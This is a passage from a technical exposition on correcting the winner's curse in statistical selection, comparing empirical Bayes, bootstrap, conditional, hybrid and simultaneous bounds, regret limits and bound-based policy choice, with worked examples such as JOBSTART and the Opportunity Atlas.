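Analysts rarely know the prior, but with enough options they can fit it to the estimated losses, an approach called empirical Bayes. The simplest version sets the prior mean μ to the average estimate and the prior variance τ² to the variance of the estimates minus the average squared standard error.

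For JOBSTART, this gives a prior mean of $776 and a prior standard deviation of about $1,160. The weight on San Jose's own estimate is 0.38, so its posterior mean is about $2,950 and its 95% lower limit is about $1,440. The hybrid method gave an estimate of $6,545 and a lower limit of $3,940. The normal prior gives lower figures because, under it, a result as extreme as San Jose's is mostly luck.

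That prior fits these data poorly. The 12 estimates other than San Jose's have a variance of 1.3 million, less than half of what their standard errors alone would produce. The data look like 12 similar sites and one exception, and no bell curve describes that pattern. But the disappointing replication is more consistent with the lower figure. Empirical Bayes would have forecast a replication estimate between −$190 and $6,100. The actual estimate, −$1,135, is below that range but much closer to it than to the hybrid's forecast.

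Tweedie's formula avoids the assumption of a normal prior. Measure each estimate z in units of its standard error, and let p(z) be the density of all the estimates, which a histogram approximates. The posterior mean is then

z + (d/dz) log p(z)

To see why, write p(z) as the average of φ(z − v) over the prior for v, where φ is the standard normal density. Differentiating with respect to z multiplies each term by (v − z). Dividing by p(z) then gives the average of v − z given z, which is the correction the estimate needs, so the correction depends on the prior only through p. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, credits the formula to a 1956 report by Robbins and studies it as a remedy for selection bias. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) also cites Dyson in 1926 and Eddington in 1940.

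The shape of the prior matters most for winners. Suppose 90% of options have no effect and the effects of the rest are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table compares the correct posterior mean with the one from a normal prior with the same overall variance.

| Estimate, in standard errors | Correct posterior mean | With a normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
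| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The normal prior shrinks modest estimates too little and outstanding ones far too much.

Genetic studies test hundreds of thousands of DNA variants at once, so they can estimate p(z) well. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes dividing the range of the z-values into intervals of equal width and estimating log p(z) from them. According to the same review, conditional methods correct each variant without using the others. But Tweedie's formula needs a large collection of options, so it is useless with 13 sites. The estimated curve is also least reliable at its far end, where the winner is. The formula gives only an estimate, and a bound requires knowing more about the posterior distribution.

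### The neighbourhood study

Andrews and colleagues compared empirical Bayes with their own methods on the Opportunity Atlas, a public data set by Chetty and colleagues. For each census tract (a small neighbourhood), the Atlas estimates the adult income rank of children from households at the 25th income percentile. Bergman and colleagues used the Atlas in an experiment in and around Seattle that helped families with housing vouchers move to roughly the top third of tracts.

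Andrews and colleagues applied a similar rule to the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States, each a city and its surrounding labour market. They chose the top third of tracts by estimate and asked how much higher the true average was in those tracts than in the tracts where voucher families with children already lived. The average results, in percentile points of adult income, were as follows.

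| Method | Average estimate | Average length of the 95% interval | Coverage in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 | Far below 95% in every zone |
| Empirical Bayes, normal prior | Slightly above the hybrid | 0.6 | From under 1% to over 80% |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.3 | Very close to 95% |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 19.1 | 95% |
| Simultaneous | Not reported | 6.2 | Nearly 100% |

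The paper's introduction gives somewhat larger lengths, 3.58 for the hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional method. A few very long intervals raise the conditional method's average; its median length is 10.6. Conditioning lengthens the intervals here because a third of a zone can be chosen in an enormous number of ways.

The gain from moving remains after the correction. The hybrid and simultaneous intervals exclude zero in all 50 zones, and in all but two their lower limits exceed the standard deviation of mobility across the zone's tracts. The conditional intervals include zero in 22 zones, but Andrews and colleagues see no obvious need for conditional coverage here, since the question is whether this way of choosing tracts works.

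The simulations treated the original tract estimates as the truth and added new errors. The conventional estimate was too high by 0.72 to 1.88 points, depending on the zone. The empirical Bayes estimate ranged from 1.24 points too low to 0.3 too high. It typically had the smallest median absolute error of all the estimators, but it gave the worst intervals.

Both can be true because the estimate averages over many tracts. The tracts' random errors largely cancel, so the empirical Bayes interval shrinks to about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate. An error in the prior doesn't cancel, because it pushes the selected tracts' estimates in the same direction. A bias of one point is small as a forecasting error but more than three times the interval's margin.

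Andrews and colleagues attribute the poor coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals to the normal prior. A test rejected normality in 37 of the 50 zones at the 5% level and in 27 at the 1% level. But the rank correlation between the test statistic and coverage was only −0.15, or −0.21 after an adjustment, so the test misses much of what makes the intervals fail. The simulations may also understate how well empirical Bayes performs, because they treat noisy estimates as true values, and the noise varies in size, which makes the distribution of those values less normal.

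More flexible priors might do better, and Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller have developed intervals that correct for some errors in the prior. But Andrews and colleagues knew of no proof that empirical Bayes corrects the winner's curse in general.

### Bootstrap bias correction

The bootstrap estimates the bias without a prior. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputes every option's estimate, and picks the winner. The original estimates stand in for the true values, so the analyst can measure how far the winner's new estimate exceeds its original one. The average excess over a few hundred resamples is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original winner's estimate.

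Resampling goes wrong near ties because the original estimates lie further apart than the true values do. Even when two options have the same true loss, their estimates differ, and the resamples are centered on that difference. The options are then easier to tell apart in the resamples than in the original choice, so the resampled winner's estimate is exaggerated less.

With two options and normal errors, we can calculate the average error that remains after each correction. For comparison, we include cross-fitting, which uses each half of the sample to choose an option, estimates that option's loss on the other half, and averages the two estimates. All figures are in standard errors of a single estimate, and the target is the true loss of the option that looks best in the full sample.

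| True gap | No correction | Bootstrap | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| 2 | +0.21 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

When the options are truly tied, the bootstrap removes about 70% of the bias. More data doesn't raise that share, because the true gap stays at zero while the observed gap and the errors shrink together. When the gap is clear, the bootstrap subtracts slightly too much. Cross-fitting gives an estimate that is too low when there is a real gap, because each half-sample picks the worse option more often than the full sample does.

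Statisticians have proposed several fixes, including drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample, and testing whether the options could be tied and, if so, resampling as though they were. Each requires the analyst to choose a setting, such as the resample size. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, small resamples often over-corrected and left the estimate too low.

### Why no correction is exactly unbiased

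Some bias is unavoidable when the populations are normal. According to *Estimation after selection from bivariate normal population using LINEX loss function* (2019), Putter and Rubinstein proved in 1968 that no unbiased estimator of the selected option's mean exists in that case.

The truncated distribution from the conditional method shows the obstacle. Suppose the standard error is 1 and option k won by beating a runner-up at u. An unbiased estimate would have to subtract a correction h(Xₖ) that matches the average overstatement whatever the true value v is, which means

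∫ h(x) φ(x − v) dx = φ(u − v) for every v

where the integral runs over all x above u. The right-hand side is the height of the normal curve at the single point u. To reproduce it, h would have to be zero everywhere except for an infinitely tall spike at u, and no ordinary function does that. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves the corresponding result for estimates that researchers report only when they are statistically significant.

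Jeyaratnam and Panchapakesan (1983), in *An Estimation Problem Relating to Subset Selection for Normal Populations*, prove for two options that no unbiased estimator has finite variance. They add an imaginary extra measurement, which makes unbiased estimation possible, and consider the unbiased estimator with the smallest variance. Its variance grows without limit as the extra measurement becomes less informative. An unbiased estimator that didn't use the measurement could not have a smaller variance, however uninformative the measurement was.

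The proof also points to new data as the remedy. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989) proposed a second stage of sampling, which makes an unbiased estimate possible, though not necessarily the most accurate one. *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) studies trials that compare two treatments and continue with the better-looking one. In these trials, another estimator always does at least as well as the best conditionally unbiased one on mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. No other estimator always does at least as well as the average of both stages weighted by sample size, although that average is biased.

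The theorem concerns the mean error, so it doesn't conflict with the conditional estimate B(0.5), which is too high exactly half the time. It also doesn't rule out valid bounds.

### Lower limits from resampling

Resampling can also produce a bound directly. In a 2021 paper on clinical trials, Guo and He constructed a lower limit for the effect in the best-looking subgroup of patients. Before comparing the subgroups in each resample, they raise the weaker subgroups' estimates most of the way towards the winner's. This compensates for the exaggerated gaps that make the ordinary bootstrap unreliable. The size of the adjustment depends on a setting that the analyst must choose.

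Rink and Brannath, in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, bound the accuracy of a prediction model chosen for its test results. They start with bootstrap tilting, which gives more weight to the test cases the model got wrong to imitate a population where the model is less accurate. For a single model, the analyst increases the tilt until a result as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The model's accuracy in that tilted population is the lower limit.

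For a chosen model, the 5% has to be smaller. In each resample, the analyst ranks every model's accuracy within that model's own bootstrap distribution and records the highest rank. The distribution of these highest ranks shows how lucky the luckiest model tends to be, and it determines how far to tilt. Each resample uses the same cases for all the models, so the correction accounts for correlation between them. The analyst doesn't have to retrain any model.

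In simulations with 200 to 600 observations, a quarter of them used for testing, the bounds reliably reached their stated coverage. Including several models in the final test also led to better choices than testing only one, especially in small samples. The method fails if the chosen model gets every case right, because reweighting identical results changes nothing. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial limit in that case.

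### Which correction does best

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 people in total, repeating each set-up 20,000 times. They varied Cohen's d, the true gap divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The table lists the methods they recommend.

| Cohen's d | Least bias, chosen option | Least bias, best option | Interval, chosen option | Interval, best option |
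|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | Sample splitting |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid | Empirical likelihood |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid | Empirical likelihood |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | Ordinary | Ordinary |

When gaps were moderate, either Bayesian shrinkage or no correction tended to give the lowest mean squared error. When outcomes were yes-or-no, sample splitting and the hybrid method fell short of their stated coverage in small samples, while the empirical likelihood intervals stayed close to it. In simulations based on data from the online testing platform Optimizely, which included both small and null effects, cross-fitting or shrinkage was recommended for reducing bias and empirical likelihood for constructing intervals.

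These recommendations don't transfer directly to experiments of other sizes, because the winner's curse depends on the gap between options measured in standard errors, and Cohen's d ignores the sample size. With 50 people per option, a d of 0.2 is a gap of 1.4 standard errors. With 5,000 per option, it is 14, and no correction is necessary. An analyst also can't tell which row applies, because the true gap is unknown.

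The advice to cross-fit at d = 0.5 is doubtful for someone who adopts the full-sample winner. With 10 to 50 people per option, d = 0.5 is a gap of 1.6 to 3.5 standard errors, and in that range cross-fitting was more biased than the bootstrap in the earlier calculation.

### Empirical likelihood and its guarantee

The interval that Berman and colleagues propose uses empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume that outcomes are normally distributed. To test whether the best option's value could be t, the computer weights each person's outcome, using the weights closest to equal that make the larger of the two options' weighted averages exactly t. The further these weights are from equal, the less plausible t is. The interval contains every t for which this distance, measured by a likelihood ratio, is below a critical value.

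The usual critical value, from a chi-squared distribution, gives too little coverage when the options are tied, and the value that is correct for ties gives too much otherwise. The procedure therefore tests for a tie first. With 100 people, it treats the options as tied if their estimates differ by less than about 1.9 standard errors of the difference. A wrong test result changes only the critical value, and Berman and colleagues argue that this makes the method more stable than bootstraps whose resampled distribution depends on such a test.

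The theorem is of limited use for bounding a loss because it covers the best option's value, vₜ, rather than the chosen option's, and because its guarantee is only pointwise. For any fixed true values, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed to get close to 95% can depend on the unknown gap. Uniform validity is stronger because it requires the worst coverage over all possible gaps to approach 95%.

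The ordinary bound for the better-looking of two options is pointwise valid whenever their true losses differ, but it is not uniformly valid, because at every sample size some differences are small enough to behave like ties.

Testing for a tie first corrects the bound when the options are exactly tied, but it can leave a problem when the gap is small but nonzero. For example, a simpler rule for a one-sided bound on the better-looking of two options uses the critical value 1.645 if the lead exceeds the 1.9 threshold and 1.95 otherwise. When the true gap is about 1.5 standard errors of a single estimate, this bound fails 6.3% of the time instead of 5%. The excess is modest here, and it fades if the threshold rises with the sample size. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has only the pointwise guarantee and recommend it mainly for its speed and its stability in finite samples.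 Andrews and colleagues, whose own proofs are uniform, advise caution about any correction without such a proof.

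## Bounding the gap to the best option, and choosing by the bound

The bounds so far apply to the chosen option's own loss. Judging the choice itself requires a bound on regret, the amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of the best option's. Hsu (1981), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"*, derived upper limits on every option's distance from the best that all hold at once with a stated probability. This approach is called multiple comparisons with the best.

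### An upper bound on regret

Suppose the errors are independent and every estimate has the same standard error σ. Take one fixed option and measure how far each other option's error exceeds its error. Let d be the level, in standard errors, that the largest of these differences stays below in 95% of repetitions. Then, with probability at least 95%,

vₜ − vₖ ≤ dσ − (Xₖ − Xᵣ), or zero if that is negative

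where t is the best option, k the chosen one and r the runner-up, so that Xₖ − Xᵣ is the observed lead.

The proof is short. Nobody knows which option is best, but it is a fixed one, so in 95% of repetitions no other option's error exceeds its error by more than d standard errors. If the chosen option is the best one, regret is zero and the bound holds. If not, then

vₜ − vₖ = (Xₜ − Xₖ) + σ(zₖ − zₜ) ≤ (Xₜ − Xₖ) + dσ

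Because the best option did not win, its estimate Xₜ is no higher than the runner-up's estimate Xᵣ, so replacing Xₜ with Xᵣ gives the bound. If several options tie for best, t can be any of them.

With two options, the difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, so d is 1.645 × √2 = 2.33. The table compares d with the result of subtracting the lower end of the winner's simultaneous interval from the upper end of the runner-up's.

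| Options | d | From simultaneous intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 4.78 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 5.14 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 5.60 |

Suppose five reading programmes have estimated gains of 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 2. Then dσ is 6.1 points and the lead is 3, so the district can be 95% confident that no other programme would have beaten the one it picked by more than 3.1 points. The simultaneous intervals would give a bound of 7.3 points. If the lead were 6.1 points or more, the bound would be zero, and the district could be 95% confident that it had picked the best programme.

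In *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*, Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain why the correction is so small. Suppose an analyst tests, for each option, the hypothesis that it is the best. Only one of these hypotheses is true, so the analyst can wrongly reject at most one and needs no correction for testing them all. Each test needs only a one-sided correction for the option's m − 1 rivals. Their example is a drug that works differently in patients with different variants of a gene. Doctors want to know which group benefits most and which groups benefit practically as much. A group belongs in the second category if the upper limit on its distance from the best is small enough.

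The limits hold for all the options at once, so they remain valid if the chooser switches to a different option. If the district instead adopts the programme with an estimate of 9, its regret is at most 12 − 9 + 6.1 = 9.1 points.

The bound also helps in choosing a sample size. The winner's lead is never negative, so its regret is at most dσ in 95% of repetitions, whatever the true values are. To keep regret below 2 points with five programmes, the district needs a standard error of about 0.65, which takes roughly nine times as many pupils as a standard error of 2. Bechhofer asked a similar question in 1954. Hsu's later paper, *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, shows that one set of two-sided intervals supports both Bechhofer's kind of conclusion and Gupta's, which is a list of options that contains the best.

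When the standard errors differ, the analyst takes each rival's estimate minus the winner's, adds a critical value times the standard error of that difference, and uses the largest result. For JOBSTART, a union bound over the 12 comparisons with San Jose gives a critical value of 2.64. San Jose's regret is then at most about $2,760, a limit set by Atlanta. None of the other sites gives a value above $1,000. Despite San Jose's large lead, Atlanta's estimate is too imprecise to rule out that Atlanta was better.

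Shared estimation errors make regret easier to bound than loss, because they cancel in the difference between estimates. In the earlier example of two classifiers tested on the same cases, suppose the estimated error rates are 10% and 10.5%. The simultaneous bound on the winner's true error rate is 1.3 points above its estimate, but the bound on its regret is 0.2 points.

### Choosing the option with the best bound

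The chooser could pick the option with the lowest upper bound on loss instead of the one with the lowest estimate. Suppose option A has an estimated loss of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, and option B has 0.12 with a standard error of 0.01. With the simultaneous critical value for two options, 1.95, the upper bounds are 0.178 for A and 0.140 for B, so the chooser would pick B even though A has the lower estimate.

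The bound of 0.140 stays valid after this switch, because simultaneous bounds hold for all the options at once.

The conditional and hybrid bounds do not stay valid if the chooser picks by the bound, as Andrews and colleagues say, because they assume the chooser picked the option with the best estimate. Computing a conditional bound for each option and keeping the option whose bound looks best would bring back the original problem, because the chooser would again be selecting on luck.

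An analyst who fixes the new rule in advance can recompute the conditional bound for it. The simultaneous bound is each option's estimate plus a known constant, so the new rule only changes the cut-off below which an option wins. B would have won with any estimated loss below 0.159, which is 3.9 standard errors above its observed 0.12. Its conditional bound under this rule is 0.137, slightly lower than the simultaneous bound of 0.140.

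### Policy Learning with Confidence

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, turn this choice into a general rule. It picks the option with the largest value of

Xᵢ − cσᵢ

where c is the simultaneous critical value, and reports that largest value as the guarantee. When the errors are normal with known standard errors and correlations, the chosen option's true value is at least the reported figure with probability 1 − α. For other data the guarantee is approximate and improves with the sample size.

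They apply the rule to 14 American social programmes, each evaluated in a randomised trial. They measure each programme by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. The budget can be split in any proportions, and they analyse adult and youth programmes separately.

| Group | Chosen by | Allocation | Estimated return per dollar | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Estimate | All to one package of employment services | $1.39 | −$2.14 |
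| Adults | Bound | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, most of the rest to job training | $1.17 | $1.04 |
| Youth | Estimate | All to Head Start preschools | $1.84 | $0.48 |
| Youth | Bound | 51% to Head Start, 49% to college grants in Wisconsin | $1.64 | $0.76 |

The standard error is $1.11 for the employment services and $0.04 for Medicaid, so following the rule means accepting an estimated return 22 cents lower in exchange for a much better guarantee. JOBSTART, one of the youth programmes, has an estimated return of 20 cents and gets nothing.

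Allowing splits raises the critical value, because it adds options to the comparison. For the eight adult programmes, the critical value is about 2.5 if the whole budget must go to one programme and about 3.2 if any split is allowed. With the budget restricted to one programme, Medicaid would have a lower bound of about $1.06, slightly better than the split's $1.04. Splitting does help for the six youth programmes, because Head Start alone would have a lower bound of only about $0.72.

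The rule also limits regret. When all the lower bounds hold, the chosen option's value is at least its own bound, which is at least the best option's bound, Xₜ − cσₜ. The regret is therefore at most σₜ(c − zₜ). Since zₜ falls below −1.645 only 5% of the time, regret is at most (c + 1.645)σₜ with probability at least 90%. For options A and B, that limit is 0.036 if B is truly the best and 0.144 if A is. The limit depends on the best option's standard error, whereas the matching limit for choosing by the estimate depends on the largest standard error among all the options. The penalty makes it unlikely that a badly measured option wins by luck, as it can when choosing by the estimate.

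Chernozhukov and colleagues tested both rules in simulations based on three field experiments. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best option's value.

| Simulated study | Average regret, by estimate | Average regret, by bound | 95th percentile, by estimate | 95th percentile, by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination in India, measles shots given | 8.0% | 8.9% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Vaccination in India, shots per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
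| Health savings in Kenya | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Sobriety incentives in India | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Choosing by the bound gave a higher average guarantee in all four cases, as it must. In the Kenyan case it led to clearly worse choices, because the best option there was also the least precisely measured. The simulations draw each option's error independently, but the 625 Kenyan options are different ways of assigning five savings schemes to the same 691 people, so their real errors are strongly correlated.

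### Choosing with a later test in mind

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, consider a firm or hospital that uses one data set to learn a rule for deciding who gets which treatment, and then has to show on separate test data that the rule beats current practice. A rule chosen only for its predicted gain often fails that test. Their method maximises both the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in the test.

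The test reweights each person's outcome by the chance that the new rule would have given them the treatment they got, divided by the chance they actually had of getting it. If the new rule is very different from current practice, a few people get most of the weight and the standard error is large.

A partial move towards a new rule has the same z-score as a bigger move in the same direction, because the improvement and its standard error grow in proportion. The most statistically significant rule therefore moves in the best direction until some person's chance of getting some treatment falls to zero. Going further means changing direction, and every extra gain in expected improvement then lowers the z-score. Bastani and colleagues prove this trade-off and give a formula for the highest expected z-score of any rule, so an analyst can check in advance whether the test data could confirm any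 improvement. In unusual cases, the z-score of the rule with the highest expected improvement can fall towards zero as more people join the test.

The final test is valid as an ordinary test because the learning step never uses the test outcomes. The trade-off assumes that the average outcomes and their variances are known. In practice they come from a prediction model, whose errors can lead to a poor rule, which the test should then fail to confirm.

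A higher z-score also doesn't imply a higher lower limit. A rule with an estimated gain of 1 point and a standard error of 0.25 has a z-score of 4, while one with an estimated gain of 3 points and a standard error of 1 has a z-score of 3. Their ordinary 95% lower limits are 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the rule with the lower z-score has the higher limit.

### A bound on the best achievable value

A funder may want a lower bound on the value of the best possible rule before committing to any rule. A lower bound on the value of a worse rule also holds for the best one, and Ponomarev and Semenova (2024) show in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* that it can be tighter than a bound estimated for the best rule itself.

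In their example, a treatment slightly helps one group and slightly harms another, and outcomes have a variance of 10 without treatment and 1 with it. The best rule treats only the first group. Suppose there are 10,000 people, half in each group, with half of each group treated at random. The estimated value of the best rule has a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.014 for treating everyone. On average, the lower confidence limit is higher for treating everyone if its true value is less than 0.031 below the best rule's.

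With larger samples, the advantage lasts only if the treatment's effects are small enough to stay comparable to the standard error. Ponomarev and Semenova prove that the advantage shrinks faster than the standard error under a "margin condition", which limits how many people can have effects close to zero. When that condition fails, standard methods for bounding the best rule's value may also fail.

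Their remedy is to list a limited number of plausible rules and report the largest of the rules' simultaneous lower bounds. They apply it to an American trial under the Job Training Partnership Act, which offered training to randomly selected applicants. The sample has 9,223 people, and the outcome is earnings over 30 months.

| Rule or rules behind the bound | 95% lower bound on the best rule's gain |
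|---|---|
| Train everyone | $718 |
| Rule learned from past earnings (regression) | $394 |
| Rule learned from past earnings (random forest) | $518 |
| Rule learned from past earnings and schooling (random forest) | $348 |
| Best of three cut-offs for years of schooling | $783 |
| Best of 12 cut-offs | $650 |
| Best of 12 cut-offs, ignoring those clearly behind | $724 |

The learned rules give worse bounds than training everyone. The short list gives the best bound, but only if the analyst wrote it without looking at the results. Economists have analysed this trial many times, so it's hard to be sure that earlier findings didn't influence the three cut-offs. The bounds from 12 cut-offs depend less on that judgement.

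Ponomarev and Semenova warn that their bounds are generally not valid for a chosen option. However, the version with the full simultaneous correction has the same form as the guarantee of Chernozhukov and colleagues, so it does hold for the option that attains it. The warning matters for the version that ignores options clearly behind the best. Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a similar screening step and find that it can be much more aggressive when only the best option's value matters. Their screen for the chosen option is more cautious and uses a tenth of the permitted error, so the guarantee gets slightly worse if no option is far enough behind to exclude. The analyst must decide before seeing the data whether to screen.

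### What a cautious choice gives up

Choosing by the bound favours well-measured options, which are often established ones with long records. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing by the estimate to minimise regret, and cite theoretical work showing that in large samples this choice minimises the worst-case regret. Their simulations support this advice but aren't conclusive, because they give every option the same outcome variance. When the groups are also equal in size, the two rules pick the same option.

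Choosing by the estimate selects A, while choosing by the bound on loss selects B. If the errors are independent and normal, choosing by the estimate has an average regret of at most 0.007, whichever option is truly better, and no other rule has a lower worst case. Choosing by the bound has an average regret of up to 0.029 when A is better and almost none when B is. The regret bound from the start of this section also favours A. With 95% confidence, A is at most 0.048 worse than B, while B could be up to 0.088 worse than A. The chooser therefore has to decide whether to guard against loss or regret.

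With many options, either rule can do badly. Suppose a district knows the value of its current programme exactly and tests 20 new ones, each with a standard error of 1 point. If all 20 are truly 1 point worse, a district that chooses by the estimate replaces its current programme 97% of the time, and one that chooses by the bound does so about 0.1% of the time. If one is 2 points better and the rest are far worse, the district adopts the better programme 98% of the time when it chooses by the estimate, but only 21% of the time when it chooses by the bound. Choosing by the bound therefore suits a field where most new ideas fail, but works poorly where finding a rare large success matters most.

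The size of the penalty is also hard to defend as a preference. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that a risk-averse person whose beliefs match the estimates would apply a penalty of some multiple of the standard error, if any mixture of options is allowed. But that multiple should depend on how risk-averse the person is, whereas the simultaneous critical value depends on the number of options. If B's estimated loss were 0.16 instead of 0.12, the bounds would be 0.178 for A and 0.180 for B, and the rule would pick A. Adding 98 clearly worse options to the comparison would change the bounds to 0.231 and 0.193, and the rule would pick B, even though the evidence about A and B had not changed.

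Shrinkage towards a prior mean can also favour the better-measured option, as it did with the two reading programmes earlier, without assuming any dislike of risk. But it penalises an imprecise estimate only when that estimate is better than the prior mean. If both estimates were worse than the prior mean, shrinkage would help the imprecise option, while choosing by the bound would still penalise it.

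## Choosing a method and checking a reported bound

Five questions settle most of the choice between methods. The analyst should answer them in this order, before seeing the estimates.

| Question | Answer | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantity matters? | The gap to the best option | Hsu's limit on regret | Errors that the options share cancel in the comparison. |
| | The best option's value | Zoom interval | It covers the best option's value as well as the chosen one's. |
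| | The chosen option's value, counting only the cases in which that option won | Conditional bound | Other bounds can fail in those cases. |
| | The chosen option's value, whichever option wins | Next question | |
| Is the selection rule fixed and on record? | No, but the options come from a list written in advance | Simultaneous bound | It holds for any choice from the list. |
| | No, and the data suggested new options | Fresh data | Nobody can count the options that other data would have suggested. |
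| Are the covariances known? | No | Locally simultaneous bound with a union bound | It holds however the errors are related. |
| How close are the leaders likely to be? | Nearly tied | Simultaneous bound | It gives the best lower limit on value in a near tie. |
| | Far apart, or nobody knows | Hybrid bound | It costs little when the leader is clear and stays finite when it isn't. |
| Can anyone collect fresh data? | Yes | Ordinary bound from the new data alone | The new data played no part in the choice. |

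The first choice is between conditional and unconditional coverage, and Bakshi and colleagues give a simple way to make it. Someone asking how well drug A works, because drug A won the trial, needs conditional coverage. Someone asking whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, works as well as it used to may need only unconditional coverage. Wanting a p-value is another reason to lean towards conditional methods, since Neufeld and colleagues point out that it's unclear how to derive one from an unconditional interval. But a conditional bound requires a recorded selection rule and known covariances. Without them, the analyst has to split the sample or collect more data.

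The covariances can be available for one analysis of a data set but not for another. Zrnic and Fithian studied online requests that raters had scored for politeness, to find which of 21 linguistic habits had the largest effect. When they ranked the habits by correlation with politeness, words of gratitude ranked first, but the dependence between the 21 correlations was intractable, so they could only use methods that allow a union bound. When they ranked the habits by regression coefficient, indirectness ranked first, and they could also use the conditional and hybrid methods because the regression came with a standard estimate of the covariances.

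The fourth question is about what the analyst expects, not what the estimates show, because choosing a limit after seeing both raises the error rate. If an analyst computes the conditional and simultaneous 95% lower limits and reports the higher one, that limit is too high 6.2% of the time with two equally good options and independent errors, and 6.7% of the time with ten. Computing each limit at 97.5% keeps the error rate of the higher one to at most 5%, but raises the simultaneous margin for two options from 1.95 standard errors to 2.24.

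Fresh data come last because they cost the most, though the new sample can be smaller than the original. In JOBSTART, the simultaneous margin was 2.657 standard errors. An ordinary bound from new participants would match that margin with 38% of the original sample, which for San Jose means 64 people instead of 167.

### A coverage check anyone can run

Formulas for coverage exist only for simple cases, but a short simulation can check any method, including one that somebody else used.

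1. Assume a true value for every option.
2. Draw an estimate for each option by adding random errors with the reported standard errors and correlations.
3. Choose an option by the rule actually used, including any filter such as "publish only if significant".
4. Compute the bound with the same code as in the real analysis.
5. Record a miss if the lower limit is above the chosen option's assumed value, then repeat from step 2.

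The five reading programmes in the previous section had estimated gains of 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 2. The table shows the results the check would give for two one-sided 95% bounds, given enough runs.

| Assumed true values | Coverage, ordinary bound | Coverage, simultaneous bound |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 77% | 95% |
| Gaps 0.68 times the estimated ones | 84% | 96% |
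| Gaps as estimated | 88% | 97% |
| Gaps three times the estimated ones | 95% | 99% |

The factor of 0.68 allows for the noise that spreads the estimates out, as in the JOBSTART simulations. The ordinary bound looks perfect in the last row, so a check that uses only well-separated options proves very little. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary 90% intervals for a winner. The intervals covered the true value in 88.8% of simulated datasets when the signal was strong, 77.9% when it was moderate and 0.85% when there was none.

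The check should cover true gaps from zero to about four standard errors, not only exact ties, because the bound that tests for a tie first did worst when the gap was about 1.5 standard errors. If the standard errors differ, the check should include a case in which the noisier options are truly worse, which is the hardest case for the simultaneous bound. For a conditional guarantee, the analyst should include cases in which a poor option sometimes wins and count misses separately for each winner.

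### How many runs

The share of runs that cover the truth is itself an estimate. Its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true coverage and n is the number of runs. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) turns this around to find the number of runs needed. For a standard error of 0.5 percentage points at 95% coverage,

n = 95 × 5 / 0.5² = 1,900

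The same precision takes 10,000 runs at 50% coverage, the worst case. Few researchers seem to do this calculation. Of the 87 simulation studies in the paper's review that reported a number of runs, only four justified the number.

Suppose the analyst rejects a method when its measured coverage is more than 1.645 standard errors below 95%. This check rejects a method whose true coverage is 95% about 5% of the time. It rejects a method whose true coverage is 93% about 40% of the time with 200 runs, 80% with 820, 95% with 1,500 and 98% with 1,900.

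Checking conditional coverage takes many more runs, because only the runs in which the option won count. If an option wins 2% of the time, it takes 95,000 runs to get about 1,900 wins. In the 2,000 datasets that Neufeld and colleagues used to test the Bonferroni interval, the wrong option won about 180 times. Coverage in those cases was 81%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that it's below 90%.

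The check is itself subject to the winner's curse. If an analyst tries 20 sets of true values with 1,900 runs each, and coverage is exactly 95% in all of them, the lowest estimated coverage will average about 94.1%. Rerunning the worst case with new random numbers corrects this bias.

Drawing normal errors also assumes that the normal approximation is right, which is why Andrews and colleagues say their neighbourhood simulations can't test it. An analyst who has the individual records can resample people instead, as Andrews and colleagues did with the donations. Resampling matters most for small samples and yes-or-no outcomes, where Berman and colleagues found the hybrid method's coverage too low.

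### Common failures and their signs

The most damaging failure is leaving options out of the count. If an analyst corrects for 5 equally good options but tried 100, the 95% bound covers the true value only 36% of the time. With independent errors, the general formula is

coverage = 0.95^(options tried / options counted)

so trying twice as many options as the analyst counted lowers coverage to 90%, and trying ten times as many lowers it to 60%.

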